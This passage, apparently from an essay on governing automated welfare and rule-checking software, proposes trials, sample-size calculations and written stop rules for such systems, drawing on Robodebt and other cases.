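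Carney concludes that remedies for individuals, though necessary, miss most of the harm when software makes the same mistake many times a week. A single lawsuit did end Robodebt for everyone, but it took more than three years and succeeded because the scheme was unlawful, whereas the thought experiment imagines a lawful one. The experiment cannot show how likely such a scheme is, and it relies heavily on a single scandal. But the weakness it identifies is general, since explanations and appeals in Finland, Canada and the EU also help only after somebody has complained.

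Carney wants a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints, and opposes applying Canadian or European risk levels to welfare. The earnings errors were often small in any one fortnight, so a risk score would have rated them as minor. If 100,000 people each lost a hypothetical A$8 a fortnight, their combined loss over five years would be A$104 million.

### Five trials for a norm-checking system

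Carney doubts that a government will pilot a scheme once it has budgeted for the savings, and suggests treating the first roll-out as a trial whose results can still change the design. An authority that buys a norm-checking system has less money at stake and can test more. It should start with trials that cannot harm anyone.

| Trial | Link it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams encode the same rules | The encoded rules match the law | Mistakes that both teams make |
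| Shadow run on past and live cases | The same link, with real data | How officials react to warnings |
| Blind re-decision of a random sample | Measures the errors for the first two links | Why the errors happen |
| Randomised roll-out | Officials act on the checks, and errors and delays fall | Whether citizens benefit from the trace |
| Comprehension test with applicants | Citizens understand the reasons and, in part, use them | Whether ill or indebted people follow through |

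Two teams, each with a lawyer and a programmer, encode the ordinance independently. The authority then runs the same cases through both versions, and another lawyer settles every difference. This comparison cannot reveal exceptions that both teams missed, and people miss the same ones more often than chance would predict. Two teams that each missed four of 40 exceptions at random would have only 4 × 4 / 40 = 0.4 misses in common on average, but in the bankruptcy experiment every team of computer scientists missed the same ambiguity. Somebody who has written no code should therefore also read the ordinance and list its vague terms.

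A shadow run starts with past cases because they take little effort to test. Where the software and the official disagree, the software may be wrong, the official may have been wrong, or the file may lack a fact that the official knew. The run then moves to live cases, which reveal problems that don't show up in tidy old files, such as blank fields, late data and a limit that changes in the middle of a case. Officials must not see the output during the run, or it will influence them. The run also shows which checks produce false warnings, so developers can fix them before officials learn to ignore the tool.

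In a blind re-decision, experienced reviewers from outside the project decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the original outcome or the software's warnings. They should be free to contact the applicant, because the file may not show, for example, that a deposit was a gift. Two reviewers should decide some of the cases independently. If they disagree in 6% of those cases, a good part of a measured error rate of 10% reflects differences of opinion. The authority needs to measure errors this way both before and after it introduces the tool. Doing so would have spared the Social Security Administration its uncertainty about Insight.

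In a randomised roll-out, offices receive the tool in random order, and the authority compares errors and waiting times between offices that have it and those that do not have it yet. The random order avoids a problem in Insight's early figures, where the analysts who chose to use the tool may have been the careful ones.

Before the roll-out, applicants take a comprehension test. They read invented refusal letters based on the software's trace, some of which contain a planted error. They answer factual questions about the letters and say whether they would object. A field test can then compare two letters on real applicants.

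### How many cases a trial needs

If a city finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases, the true error rate of its software could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, each case has a 99% chance of being right, so the chance that all 300 are right is 0.99^300, or about 5%. In an authority with 100,000 decisions a year, a 1% error rate means 1,000 wrong decisions. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after a sample without errors is three divided by the number of cases, so reviewers would need 3,000 cases without an error to bring it down to 0.1%.

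The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the plausible rate doubles to 2%.

Random samples can also miss rare situations. If an exception applies to one case in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 cases involves it. Such a test could easily have missed the error in the French family benefit simulator, which concerned one-child families overseas. The authority should add hand-picked cases for every exception in the law.

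A trial of whether errors fall needs many more cases. Suppose officials without the tool get 10% of decisions wrong and the tool reduces this to 8%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of cases in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200.

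With 3,200 cases in each group, the authority would expect 320 errors without the tool and 256 with it. Chance alone makes the gap between two such groups vary by about 23 errors either way. The expected gap of 64 is 2.8 times as large, which is just enough for the trial to detect the difference.

| Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
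| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |

These figures treat every case as independent, but cases from one office resemble each other because the same people handle them. If 1% of the variation in errors lies between offices and the reviewers take 100 cases from each, the required number of cases grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.01, or about two, to 6,400 cases from 64 offices in each group. With only ten offices in each group, no number of cases would be enough, because each group could never provide more information than 1,000 independent cases. Comparing each office with its own earlier results reduces the requirement. A city with a single tax office could switch the warnings on for a random half of its cases, but officials would apply what they learned to the other half, so the trial would understate the benefit.

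The field test of letters is the most demanding. To detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of wrongly refused people who object, the authority needs about 290 such people for each letter. If one refusal in ten is wrong, reviewers must re-decide 2,900 refusals per letter to find them. Comparing two letters would therefore identify about 580 people who should have received money. The authority has to correct all these decisions, whether or not the person objected, as soon as the time for objecting has run out. Even that delay is hard to justify for people who cannot pay their rent, so a sensible trial would begin with small tax debts.

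### Who can stop the system

The department that runs a system is badly placed to decide whether to stop it, because it has promised the savings and will have to explain any failure. It should still have a duty to pause the system, because it will usually see the problem first. But a body that neither built the software nor benefits from it should also have the power to order a stop and approve a restart. An ombudsman who can only make recommendations does not seem to be enough, since the Australian health department merely noted the advice to let aged care assessors override the tool. The Royal Commission's proposed body would monitor and audit, and Carney wants it to have enforcement powers too. Australia set up an AI Safety Institute in 2026, but Carney finds its enforcement powers unclear.

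The stop rule should exist in writing before launch, with numbers in it, or every bad month will have an excuse. Suppose the authority expects an error rate of 8% and reviewers blindly re-decide 200 cases a month. They would find about 16 errors in a normal month. A rule could require a pause at 25 or more:

- If the true rate is still 8%, this happens in about 2% of months, or roughly one chance in five over a year.
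- If the rate has jumped to 15%, the rule triggers in the first month with a probability of about 86%.

Because some alarms will be false, an alarm should lead the authority to pause the tool and investigate before deciding whether to scrap it. If a lawyer confirms that an encoded rule contradicts the ordinance, or a court rejects the reading behind it, the authority should switch off that check the same day, without waiting for statistical evidence. It should then search its records for everyone the rule affected and correct those decisions, even if nobody has objected.

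Norm-checking systems are relatively easy to switch off. If Amsterdam turned off its prototype's warnings, officials could still decide cases by consulting the ordinance. A program that calculates millions of payments is much harder to stop, as the British argument about Universal Credit shows. An authority that wants to be able to switch off its software has to keep staff who can do the work by hand, and their salaries reduce the savings that justified the software.

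### The case against heavy testing

This testing takes time and money. If a blind re-decision takes an hour, the basic comparison of 3,200 cases per group takes 6,400 hours, or about four years of one person's work. The version that allows for differences between offices takes eight years. The reviewers are experienced staff, whom an authority with a backlog can least spare.

Waiting also does harm. If a tool cuts errors from 10% to 8% in an authority that makes 100,000 decisions a year, each year of delay means 2,000 wrong decisions that the tool would have prevented. Manual work gets no such scrutiny, although British claimants wait months for a decision and most appeals that reach a hearing succeed. Santow and Sacher, two of the bill's critics, concede in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) that humans are not always better than machines at making decisions.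 Requiring proof only from software would keep a bad manual system in place just because it is older.

The argument against waiting is strong when a long trial would keep the tool from everyone. It is weaker against a randomised roll-out, in which half the offices already have the tool and waiting leads to only 1,000 avoidable errors a year. It is weakest against the encoding comparison and the shadow run, which could find a misread rule in a few months at modest cost. A single misread rule that wrongly refuses 3% of applicants would add 3,000 errors a year, more than the tool prevents.

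Small towns could share the expensive part of testing, which is finding out whether officials read the software's warnings. That probably depends more on screen design than on the city, so one large trial across many authorities could serve them all. Each city would still have to test its own encoded rules, because these are local.

It would also have to retest them whenever they change. With a retroactive ordinance like Amsterdam's, a city could not finish even the cheap trials on the final text before the rules took effect.
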